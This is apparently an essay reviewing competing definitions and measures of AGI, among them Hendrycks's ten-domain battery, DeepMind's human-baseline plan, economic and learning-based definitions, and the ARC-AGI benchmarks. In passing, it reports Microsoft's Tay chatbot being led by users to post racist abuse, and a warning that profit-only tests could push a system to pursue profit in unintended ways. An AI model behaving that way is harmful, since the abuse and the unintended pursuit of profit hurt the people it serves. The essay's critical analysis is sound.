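| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

More than half of GPT-5's points came from knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and it earned none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and his co-authors call such an uneven profile "jagged".

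The battery is a list of task descriptions rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to raise a score by training a model on the questions, but two graders may reach different totals. In August 2026, the project page for *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score is for a model from 2025, so it does not measure how far current models are from AGI.

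The theory supplies the list of abilities but not the number of points each is worth. Planning, in the reasoning domain, is worth one point, the same as drawing circles quickly with a mouse, in the speed domain. Avoiding invented facts is worth four points, the same as transcribing speech. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes a similar criticism. It accepts that the theory anchors the definition, since the people proposing the definition cannot revise the theory to suit themselves, but argues that they still have to decide how to adapt human tests to machines, how to weight the domains, what memory a system may use, and how to combine the results.

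Even the number of domains is partly a choice. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten domains with a list of sixteen broad human abilities compiled by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors. The battery leaves out physical and sensory abilities such as touch and smell. It also splits long-term memory, a single ability on McGrew's list, into storage and retrieval. If these were one domain and the resulting nine domains had equal weight, GPT-5 would score about 61% instead of 57% without any change in the model. That difference is not huge, and there may be good reasons to separate storage and retrieval.

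Hendrycks and co-authors admit that other weights would be reasonable, but they are less clear about how the score relates to actual people. The paper explains that 100% represents somebody "highly proficient" who has mastered every domain, not merely somebody with a college degree. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes it to represent the human level, which is a natural reading of "a well-educated adult". But one of the paper's sample questions asks for the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, which many graduates have presumably forgotten or never learned. A typical graduate would probably score well below 100%, in which case a machine could outscore most well-educated adults and still not be AGI.

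*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) applies criticisms of human intelligence tests to AGI. In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring complained that intelligence is "what the tests test", since psychologists had no independent way to check that the tests measured it. The complaint would be decisive if AGI meant getting every sample question right. Hendrycks and his co-authors partly avoid it by treating success on their examples as necessary but not sufficient for success at a task. *Unsocial Intelligence* also argues that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes behaviour and evaluates it. This seems right at least about the weights given to different abilities. No experiment could show that planning deserves one point and induction four, because this depends on how much one cares about each.

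### A baseline measured on people

In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Legg and Morris, argue that earlier tests lack robust comparisons with human performance and do not cover the full breadth of human thinking. They propose ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition.

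The DeepMind and Hendrycks lists have the same number of entries, but they overlap less than that suggests. The DeepMind list has separate entries for learning, attention and social cognition, whereas the Hendrycks list spreads social skills over several domains. The DeepMind list has no separate entries for knowledge, reading and writing, or mathematics, which account for 29 of GPT-5's 57 points on the Hendrycks list. A model with GPT-5's strengths might therefore look considerably weaker on the DeepMind list, although it is impossible to say how much weaker without the tests.

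Burnell and colleagues propose to measure each faculty in three steps.

1. Evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty, keep the tasks private so that the system cannot have seen the answers, and have an independent party check the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education.
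3. For each faculty, the evaluators calculate the percentage of people whom the system outperforms. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

This baseline differs from that of Morris and colleagues, who compared a system only with people who had the relevant skill. Most adults with a secondary education cannot program or read Hungarian, so the new baseline is much easier to meet on specialised tasks. It is better suited to basic faculties such as attention, which nearly everyone has.

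Burnell and colleagues say that a hypothetical system scoring above the human median in all ten faculties would "match the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty separately, but not of all ten together. If the system is just above the median in every faculty and the ten abilities are unrelated, the chance that a given person scores below it in all ten is 1 in 1,024 (one half to the tenth power), so almost everyone would be better than the system in at least one faculty.

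Human abilities are positively correlated, as Spearman found, so the true share is larger. If scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, only 1 person in 11 would be above the median in every ability. A definition under which a system must reach the median in every faculty therefore requires more than an average person can do, even though "median" suggests an average person.

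The gap is smaller at the 99th percentile. A system at that level in ten unrelated faculties would match about 90% of people in all ten. Burnell and colleagues also want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from such a result, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability.

The framework is still a plan, and the paper shows profiles only for hypothetical systems. It also reports large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, to build new tests that would fill some of these gaps.

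The two frameworks could give the same system very different memory scores because they treat tools and other aids differently. Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including its built-in tools. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that a model's intelligence then depends on the software around it, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Hendrycks and co-authors are warier of such aids. They call using very long inputs to make up for missing long-term memory a "capability contortion", which hides the weakness and fails on work that takes weeks. A chatbot that keeps notes and rereads them before each conversation might do well on memory under the first framework but have its notes dismissed as a workaround under the second.

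### One uneven profile under different rules

Suppose that a system scores 95% in nine of the Hendrycks domains and 0% in long-term memory storage. It can discuss almost anything and solve hard problems, but it remembers nothing from one day to the next. Its average is

(9 × 95 + 0) / 10 = 85.5%.

Its minimum is 0%, but it would pass a rule that requires at least 90% in most domains, because it meets that threshold in nine out of ten.

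Majumdar defines another score, the level of performance that a system reaches on all but a small share of its tasks. If the tasks come equally from the ten domains, this system scores 95% when that share is 10%, and 0% when it is 5%.

Another possibility is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. It gives 0% here, because any product that includes zero is zero. But if the memory score rose from 0% to 5%, the geometric mean would rise from 0% to about 71%, while the ordinary average would rise only from 85.5% to 86%. Neither change seems to describe a system with almost no memory acquiring slightly more.

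Whether the system is AGI depends on the definition. The table is based on the assumption that most skilled adults would score below 95% in the same domain.

| Definition | Is it AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and co-authors | No | 85.5% is less than 100% |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 2 | Perhaps | It does most tasks well, but they also require the ability to learn new skills |
| Legg | No, if read strictly | People can typically remember what happened yesterday |
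| Marcus | Probably not | It would be hard to rely on a system that forgets every instruction overnight |
| Agüera y Arcas | Yes | It has more than enough breadth |
| OpenAI's charter | Unclear | This depends on how much paid work needs lasting memory |

The average is a poor guide in this case, as Hendrycks and co-authors warn. They say a system with a total of 90% but no memory storage would suffer from a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. That comparison supports using the minimum, so it is odd that their headline number is a sum.

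Taking the minimum of the ten scores would rate a blind person close to zero because of visual processing, even though blind people don't lack general intelligence. A lack of memory seems more serious because many other activities, from learning a job to keeping a promise, depend on memory. How much a gap matters depends on what else it prevents a system from doing, and neither the average nor the minimum measures this.

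Forecasts that use the score also need a threshold. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gives a 50% probability that some system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. A system could reach 95% with full marks in nine domains and half marks in memory storage, so it could pass Khoja's threshold without meeting the definition.

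### Paid work

Economic definitions of AGI are based on whether machines can do people's jobs rather than on lists of mental abilities. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test". As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote it, programs must be able to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform, and the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress towards human-level AI. OpenAI's later charter is stricter in one respect, because it requires a system to outperform people. A machine translator that was slightly worse than a professional but good enough for its clients would count towards Nilsson's fraction but would not meet OpenAI's standard.

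OpenAI is more lenient about how much of the work a system must do, since "most" is enough. Whether a system meets that standard can depend on how the value of work is measured. Suppose that 60 people earn $20 an hour, 40 people earn $80 an hour, and all of them work the same hours. A system that can do only the better-paid work covers 73% of the wages but 40% of the hours, so it does most of the economically valuable work if value is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by hours.

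The standard can also change over time. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that nobody can assess OpenAI's definition, because testers would have to keep up with an ever-growing set of tasks. Fixing a date and testing systems on the jobs that existed then would solve part of this problem. Without a fixed date, the success of machines might make the definition harder to satisfy. If a machine makes some kind of work very cheap, that work may shrink as a share of the economy, while the share of work that people still do better grows.

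Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. He called this the "Modern Turing Test" and used it to define "artificial capable intelligence", his term for systems that can carry out complex, multi-step tasks in the real world. The test is easy to score but is a poor measure of generality.

A system could pass a test of multiplying its money by ten through luck. If it staked everything on a fair bet with a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold return, it would pass one time in ten with almost no intelligence. A narrow trading program might also pass, while most well-educated adults would surely fail. Morris and colleagues like the test's emphasis on long, realistic tasks, but add that rewarding a system only for profit could encourage it to pursue profit in unintended ways. Hendrycks and co-authors object more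 generally to financial thresholds, such as the $100 billion in profit that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly adopted, because a product can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent, as the iPhone has.

These objections apply more to profit than to work. A phone does not do its owner's job, whereas a system that could do most jobs would need many abilities.

### Capability and deployment

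An economic definition of AGI may require either that machines be able to do the work or that they actually do it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research organisation RAND, defines AGI mainly by ability, as systems capable of doing most economically valuable work at or above human level. It distinguishes this technical capability from deployment and from any transformation of society that might follow.

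Morris and colleagues judge systems by their potential rather than their deployment for a similar reason. Whether anyone deploys a system depends on laws, ethics, safety and what people will accept, which are separate from its intelligence. For example, a system that could give excellent legal advice would be no less intelligent in a country that prohibited machines from giving it.

Still, insisting on deployment is reasonable, because systems often do better in tests than in use. Morris and colleagues, for example, rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" in principle but perhaps only "Competent" in practice, because most users could not write the instructions that produced its best pictures. Their preference for judging potential is therefore in tension with their own principle of ecological validity, which calls for tests under realistic conditions.

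A trial can test a system on real work without requiring any employer to adopt it. Researchers could give the system the same assignments, files and deadlines as a sample of employees and ask experienced managers to judge the results without knowing who produced them. Burnell and colleagues likewise recommend testing systems on complete workflows, because cognitive tests can help explain why a system fails but cannot replace observing how it performs where people will use it.

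Such a trial would also have to record time and cost, which a purely cognitive definition can ignore. Burnell and colleagues point out that a system that books a flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. Hendrycks and co-authors use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. A machine could meet their definition of AGI and still cost too much to replace anyone.

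A standard based on paid work also leaves out much of what people do with their minds. Morris and colleagues mention artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, which may have economic effects, for instance by helping someone write a bestseller or run a company, but are also valuable for other reasons. Comforting a friend, following a political argument and learning an instrument for pleasure all take intelligence, and none of them is a job. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go further and argue that OpenAI's definition assumes that other kinds of work are less valuable. That seems a little unfair, since a company might choose the definition only to predict changes in employment, for which paid work is the right thing to measure. The criticism is stronger when someone concludes that a system can do whatever people can do because it can do most jobs, since a system might meet the economic standard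 and still be very bad at much of ordinary life.

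## How the system comes by its knowledge and skills

Some definitions of AGI treat how a system acquired its abilities as the most important criterion. A test score, or the share of paid jobs the system can do, measures only what it can do when it is assessed.

People argue about where a system's starting knowledge comes from, whether the system keeps learning while people use it, and how much data or practice it needs. The answers to these questions can vary independently. For example, a chess program that taught itself over tens of millions of games learned from its own experience, but very inefficiently, and it may have stopped learning when its developers released it.

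### Four sources of knowledge

Programmers can enter a system's knowledge by hand. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to put common sense into a computer as logical statements, such as "nobody can be in two places at once." His staff wrote millions of these statements over the following decades. Anyone can inspect this knowledge, but the system is limited to what people wrote into it and what follows from that.

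In 1950, Alan Turing proposed writing a program to imitate a child's mind, which would be simpler than imitating an adult's, and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He hoped that a child's brain contained so little mechanism that a program imitating it would be easy to write. This was probably too optimistic, since psychologists have found that infants start with some grasp of objects and number.

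LLMs get most of their knowledge from text. In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or perhaps 225 billion words. Someone who read 300 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 70 years would read about 3.7 billion words, so GPT-3's training text amounted to roughly 60 such lifetimes of reading. Later models are trained on far more. Bach is referring to this volume of text when he says that a truly intelligent system would have read much less. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because a child also learns from seeing, touching and moving, which a word count leaves out.

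A system can also learn from its own trial and error. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo began by studying games between people, while its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules and played against itself. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, argued in 2025 that AI was entering an "era of experience". They think imitating people can't take a system much beyond what people already know, and that the supply of good human data is running out. Future systems would learn from long streams of their own actions and be rewarded according to measurable results, such as a user's heart rate or exam marks, rather than a person's opinion of an answer.

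The argument is strongest where results come quickly and mistakes do little harm. A game of Go can be over within minutes, and a program can lose a million games without hurting anyone. With a system that gives medical advice, it might take five years to see whether a treatment worked, and mistakes would harm patients. Good simulations would help, but building them requires people with enough medical knowledge.

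Most definitions of AGI do not mention any of these sources. If Cyc had become able to do every cognitive task that people typically do, it would have met Legg's definition, however many programmers it took. The source matters only to those who want to credit the system with what it worked out and its developers with the rest. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, takes this view. It objects that developers with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build knowledge in, can "buy" skill for a system, and that this skill hides how well the system copes with anything new.

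### The bitter lesson

In his short 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton described what seventy years of AI research had taught him. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge of their subject into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but in the long run general methods that used growing computing power did better, chiefly learning and search (trying out many possibilities). Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that Sutton presents the two approaches as a choice about how researchers spend their time, since hours spent on one are not spent on the other.

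The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield makes the opposing case in his book *Natural General Intelligence* (2023). He thinks AI researchers who draw on the study of human cognition will build more useful and effective systems, and that AI, cognitive science and neuroscience have long contributed to one another. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that Summerfield doesn't specify what he means by "useful", or for whom. The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to Sutton, whose methods are "effective" by the measures AI researchers happened to be using.

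The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Sutton's examples are mostly of researchers building in what human experts know, such as a strong chess player's knowledge of pawn structure. Summerfield's case doesn't depend on building in such knowledge, since a researcher might instead borrow a general mechanism from the brain, and that mechanism can also benefit from more computing power. For example, the layered networks that dominated image recognition for years owed part of their design to studies of cats' visual systems, and they also improved greatly with faster chips and more training images.

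LLMs are an awkward case for the bitter lesson. They are the best-known success of scale, and nobody codes their knowledge by hand, but that knowledge still comes from humans. Someone who accepts Sutton's history could expect larger language models to stay ahead or systems that learn from experience to overtake them. His later essay with Silver favours the second view.

Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, accepts that scale will eventually work, but objects that models built this way need enormous numbers of examples, and new situations are by definition ones with few examples. He therefore expects systems like GPT-4 to always struggle with novelty. The results on unfamiliar games described below make "always" look too strong, although Bennett might reply that he counts newer reasoning models as hybrids of learning and search.

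The bitter lesson is a claim about which research is most effective, so it doesn't settle what AGI is. Someone could agree with Sutton's claim and still think, as Bach does, that a system that needed 60 lifetimes of reading isn't very intelligent.

### Doing tasks and learning to do them

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* sorts definitions by whether they require a system that can do tasks "out of the box" or one that can learn to do them. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by what it can do, while Shanahan defines it as AI that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can.

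Suppose a developer lists every task that people did for pay in 2026, trains a system on each of them, and then prevents any further changes to the system. It performs all the tasks well. The following year, a hospital that uses it switches to new software for patient records, and the system makes a mistake. A nurse explains the new procedure, and the system follows it while the explanation is in front of it. The next morning it makes the same mistake, as it does every morning for a month. This system would pass a test of doing the listed tasks but fail a test of learning a new one.

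By contrast, a trainee who started at the hospital on the same day could perform only a small part of the list, but within a month she would use the new software without thinking about it. A machine that learned as she does might meet Shanahan's definition and still be unable to do most jobs.

If AGI is defined by the ability to learn, a machine with a newborn baby's abilities might qualify as soon as it is switched on, before it can do any useful task, because a baby can learn about as broad a range of tasks as any human. Meeting this definition would therefore be a poor indication of when machines will replace accountants. Machines might take less time than babies to acquire such skills, though, because a developer can copy whatever one machine has learned to all the others.

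The distinction also becomes less sharp if learning counts as a task. People can typically pick up a new board game in an evening, so a system that couldn't do this would also fail Legg's definition, even though the definition is worded in terms of doing rather than learning. The distinction is similarly unclear in Bennett's own standard for AGI, a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. A scientist's job is partly to discover things that nobody knows yet, and no list of tasks drawn up in advance can include those discoveries.

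Goldfeder and colleagues prefer definitions based on learning because, they argue, such definitions have an obvious measure, the speed with which a system adapts to new tasks. But testers would still have to choose how to measure that speed. If one system masters a task from 10 examples after an hour of computation, and another needs 1,000 examples and one minute, which one learned faster depends on whether examples or computing time is scarce. Testers would also have to choose the new tasks and check that they were new to the system, which is hard when the system was trained on most of the Internet.

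Their classification is also slightly unfair to Legg and Hutter, whom they criticise for emphasising ability over adaptability. An agent in Legg and Hutter's scheme does not know in advance which environment it is in. In their coin-guessing game, for instance, an agent that learned slowly would score lower because it loses reward for as long as it guesses badly.

### Adapting with too little knowledge and too little time

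Some people go further than Shanahan and equate intelligence with learning. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He started from the observation that ordinary programs follow a fixed procedure that their designers know to be correct, while people mostly do the best they can with whatever they have.

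- The system is finite. Its speed and memory are roughly constant, so it has to decide what to spend them on.
- The system works in real time. New tasks can turn up at any moment, and a correct answer that arrives too late may be worthless.
- The system is open. It has to cope with whatever people tell it or ask of it, including information that contradicts its beliefs and jobs beyond its present skills.

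A program that sorts lists meets none of these conditions as Wang intends them, because it has a perfect procedure for its one task and enough time to run it. A spam filter that updates itself whenever someone marks a message as junk comes closer, because it learns with limited memory, but nobody can give it any other task. In Wang's definition, openness largely takes the place of the list of tasks used in other definitions.

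Wang counts a change as adaptation if it makes sense given the system's past, whether or not it turns out well. A farmer who plants early after five warm springs has adapted, even if a late frost then kills the crop. This seems right, since nobody can guarantee that the future will resemble the past. But it makes the definition harder to test, because an observer who sees only the dead crop cannot tell a sensible farmer from a careless one.

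Wang describes the opposite of intelligence as "having a constant and invariant ability". The fixed system at the hospital is therefore close to the opposite of intelligent in his sense, even though it can do every job on the list. He grants that a fixed system is usually simpler and more efficient where conditions hardly change, and that neither a fixed system nor an intelligent one would work in a completely unpredictable world. Intelligence is worth having between these extremes, where conditions change but not too fast.

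Wang disagrees with Legg and Hutter about resources. Legg and Hutter regard adding resource limits to the definition as "either superfluous, or wrong", because people don't normally judge how intelligent something is by how many resources it uses. Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, whether explicit or implicit, and that people don't consider it intelligent to solve a problem by checking every possibility. Neither argument is decisive. A mathematician isn't stupid for taking ten years to prove a great theorem, but a procedure that would need longer than the age of the universe to choose a chess move doesn't seem intelligent, even if the move would be perfect. Some limit on resources probably belongs in the concept, but a strict one would exclude slow and careful thinkers.

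### Chollet's account of intelligence

François Chollet quantified this idea in 2019. He began with how far a system can go beyond what it has already encountered, and distinguished several degrees of generalisation.

1. No generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by looking up every possible position never meets anything new.
2. Local generalisation. An image classifier that has seen thousands of cats can recognise a new photograph of a cat.
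3. Broad generalisation. A system copes with situations in a wide area that its developers did not foresee, as a robot would if it could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.
4. Extreme generalisation. A system handles entirely new kinds of task that have only abstract features in common with what it knows. People do this, within limits.

The higher degrees require that a situation be new to the developers as well as to the system. If a programmer foresaw a problem and wrote a rule for it, the programmer did the generalising. Chollet then defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Without some of its weights and averages, his formula is

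intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)].

- Skill is how well the system performs the task after training.
- Generalisation difficulty is how much the test goes beyond the training. It is 0 if the simplest solution that fits the training examples also works on the test, and it approaches 1 if the training examples hardly help.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already had before it started, whether from its designers or, for an animal, from evolution.
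- Experience is the share of the solution that it picked up from its training on the task.

Three imaginary systems show how the parts interact.

| System | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |

A and B are equally skilled in the end, but B needed four times as much information, so its score is a quarter of A's. C performs perfectly but scores zero, because its test only repeated what it had practised. The full formula also weights the tasks and averages over the different courses of training a system might go through.

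ARC Prize uses this measure to define AGI as a system that learns as efficiently as humans. Under this definition, a machine that knew more than any person would still not be AGI if it learned less efficiently than humans.

Chollet measures the information in a solution by Kolmogorov complexity, so his formula has the same problems as Legg and Hutter's, and nobody can calculate the result for a real system. Bennett calls both measures "highly subjective" because a program's success also depends on what it runs on and acts through, and on the surroundings in which somebody judges the result. The same program may succeed or fail when what it runs on or acts through changes, so he thinks it is pointless to attribute intelligence to the program alone.

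*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, also questions whether efficiency is the right thing to measure. One speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" is just skill-acquisition efficiency, but grants that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. The other had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, not a process. An experienced judge may learn new software more slowly than her teenage son and still be the better person to ask about almost anything difficult. Chollet's formula rates the son as more intelligent, but most people would probably say that each is intelligent in a different way.

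Priors are also hard to count, because it's not obvious how to compare what evolution gave people with a language model's training on text. LLMs look very inefficient if the text counts as experience, but much better if it counts as something like evolution, so that learning starts only when a user presents a new task. Chollet responded by designing a test in which neither people nor machines should need much beyond what people have practically from birth.

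### The ARC puzzles

That test was the first ARC-AGI benchmark. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of small coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid contains green outlines, and the spaces inside them are yellow in the second. The rules rely on ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and not on language or facts. Chollet tried to keep the formula's priors and experience low and roughly equal for everyone, so that skill would indicate efficiency.

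When LeGris and colleagues at New York University tested more than 1,700 people in 2024, the average participant solved about 64% of the harder public set of puzzles. Machines did very badly for years. The table gives some scores on the benchmark's three versions, most of them published by the ARC Prize Foundation.

| Version | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
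| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 (preview) | December 2024 | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | April 2025 | about 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 77.1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's adapter | September 2026 | 99.9% |

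The 0.50% comes from a revision that the Foundation made in April. Its original March figures had another model in front, with 0.37%.

Scores dropped almost to zero with each new version, so skill at the old puzzles did not carry over well to the new ones. This supports Chollet's suspicion that part of each earlier success was specific to the test. OpenAI, for instance, had trained the o3 preview on the public training puzzles. But machines also caught up faster each time. It took about five years for a system to do well on the first version, and about six months on the third. Better general learning would explain this, but so would developers training their models on large numbers of similar puzzles, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

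*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition, describes the first two versions of the benchmark as tests of static reasoning and the third as a test of interactive reasoning, which requires exploration, planning, memory and working out what the goal is. The system sees a 64×64 grid and a set of possible actions but isn't told the rules. It may find that one action moves a block, that the block opens a door when it touches a certain shape, and that going through the door ends the level. Later levels combine these discoveries in harder ways. According to *Schema* (2026), the third version has 25 public games, with 183 levels in total, and 110 private games, half for the organisers' own evaluations and half for a competition.

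Human players can solve all the games, so completing them isn't enough for a full score. Systems are scored on action efficiency, which compares the number of moves a system needs in a game it has never seen with the number people needed on their first try. The penalty for extra moves is quadratic, so if a person finished a level in 10 moves and a system took 20, the system would earn a quarter of the credit for that level. According to *Schema*, later levels carry more weight.

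A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra solved 62.7% of the games. A system would score about 63% if it finished every level but took 26% more moves than the human baseline each time. It could also get that score by playing some games perfectly and getting stuck in others.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes combining data, time, computation and risk into a count of moves as an "opinionated" choice. Counting moves allows a direct comparison between people and machines and penalises wasted moves, but a system could write a million words to itself between two moves without affecting its score. The count also leaves out what happened before the game began. A person and a machine might both need 50 moves, the person after a childhood of ordinary play and the machine after training on more text and more practice games than anyone could get through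 in many lifetimes.

The benchmark thus measures only part of what Chollet's formula requires. It measures how much experience a system needs inside the game, which is an advance on exams that mainly test knowledge, but it leaves out most of the experience the system already had. Bach could accept the 99.9% figure and still object that the system had been trained on too much text.

### What counts as the system

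GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day, 37 percentage points apart, with two different harnesses. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and the Foundation treats its score as the like-for-like figure. The other harness used OpenAI's own method of keeping the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

A person who forgot her own thoughts after every move, and had only a record of what had happened, would also play worse. She would have to keep working out why she had pushed the block to the left. It would be strange to call her a poor learner when she lacked a way to keep what she had learned. On this view, the higher score is the better measure because the memory is part of the system people actually use.

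The standard score is still the right one for comparing models, since the other companies' models were not run with their own best software. It also guards against crediting a model with its developers' skill, because on Chollet's account some of the skill would be theirs if they had adjusted the surrounding software to suit these games. A memory that only keeps the model's reasoning contains no information about doors or blocks, so it looks more like a general ability than a hint. One way to check would be to see whether the same adapter, unchanged, helps as much on unfamiliar tasks of a quite different kind.

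Bennett's objection to judging a program on its own was abstract, but here there is a number to illustrate it. Whether "GPT-6 Astra" learns as efficiently as people depends on which software comes with it, so anyone who reports a score should say which system produced it. This matters more for definitions based on learning than for most others, because learning depends on retaining information from one moment to the next.

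*ARC-AGI-3* defines beating the benchmark as matching or exceeding human action efficiency, on average, across all the private games. A result on the public games would not meet this standard, because developers can study those games. *Schema*, from September 2026, tests its method on the 25 public games because the organisers do not release the others for general academic use. Its results are therefore not directly comparable with the Foundation's.

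### Learning after release

In ARC-AGI-3, a system learns the rules of a game in order to finish it, but it may or may not retain what it learned for the next game or the next week. Researchers call this retention continual learning, and the fixed system at the hospital lacked it.

A deployed LLM can take in new information in three ways. It can use information provided during a conversation, which works well but ends with the conversation. Software around the model can save notes and show them to it again later. The third way, and the only one that changes the model itself, is for developers to change its weights, the numbers in the network that store what it learned in training.

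Developers usually keep the weights fixed between releases, partly because training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Another reason is that a system that learns from the public can be taught harmful behavior. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that picked up material from its conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had led it to post racist abuse.

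In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT showed that a language model can partly teach itself. They had a fairly small model read a passage, write its own study notes, and then train on those notes, which changed its weights. They rewarded it for notes that led to better answers later. Without the passage in front of it, the model answered 47.0% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% when it had trained on the passage alone. But as the model went through more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. The experiment doesn't show how the largest models of 2026 would do.

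In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a self-published monograph, Kriuk (2026) says that current models adapt to new tasks mainly through prompting (giving instructions), fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and retrieval (looking up stored documents). He objects that a person has to choose the instructions, training settings and documents, so the human "has been moved, not removed". The objection is reasonable for fine-tuning, which usually takes an engineer, but less convincing for prompting. An employer also has to tell a new accountant what the firm wants, and nobody concludes from this that the accountant cannot adapt.

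It is harder to say whether saved notes count as learning. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores, measured in 2026, shows how much a system can gain by keeping its earlier reasoning, but only over the course of a game. Notes may be enough for facts, such as which menu the hospital's new software uses, but they seem less suited to skills. Someone who has read a full set of notes on playing the violin still cannot play it. A system that had to reread ten thousand pages of notes before each task would also be slow, even if it could find the right page.

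Wang's definition requires a single system to adapt over its lifetime, with an internal state that never returns to an earlier one. A model that starts each conversation from the same state adapts only within that conversation. Notes that persist between conversations bring it closer to meeting the definition, but someone applying the definition would have to decide whether the notes are part of the system. Chollet's formula is easier to satisfy because it measures how efficiently a system acquires a skill and does not require the skill to last for any particular length of time.

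An experiment could distinguish learning within a task from learning that lasts. Researchers could give a system 25 unfamiliar games in a row, then compare its play on a 26th with that of an identical copy that had not seen the first 25. People would probably improve, because they would pick up general habits, such as trying each action once before making a plan. A system without lasting memory would play the 26th game no better than its copy, however well it had played the others.

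## Whether AGI needs a body

People who argue about whether AGI needs a body can mean quite different things by the question. There are at least four positions.

- Physical tasks belong to the definition. Marcus's kitchen task points towards this view.
- A system needs a body to acquire general intelligence, even if it will only ever do mental work. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue for this in an essay for a symposium of the AAAI, a scientific society for AI.
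- A body helps a system to become intelligent, but the system could manage without one. Goertzel (2004), in *Post-Embodied AI*, holds this view.
- A body is irrelevant. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig came close to this in 2023 when they argued that LLMs were already AGI.

### Coffee in a stranger's kitchen

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak once said that no robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a participant's account of a workshop Goertzel helped organise, turns this remark into a test. The robot must knock on the front door of an ordinary home, explain itself, find the kitchen, find the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The householder must have no connection with the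 robot's developers and no special knowledge of robots.

The participant wanted a task that a general intelligence could do but a hand-coded program could not. Hand-coding all the necessary skills would cost more than building a coffee machine into the robot, so the only economical approach would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore. This argument was stronger when hand-coding was the main alternative. A company can now train a robot on recordings of people making coffee in many kitchens, and that robot might pass the test but be unable to do a similar chore, such as making toast.

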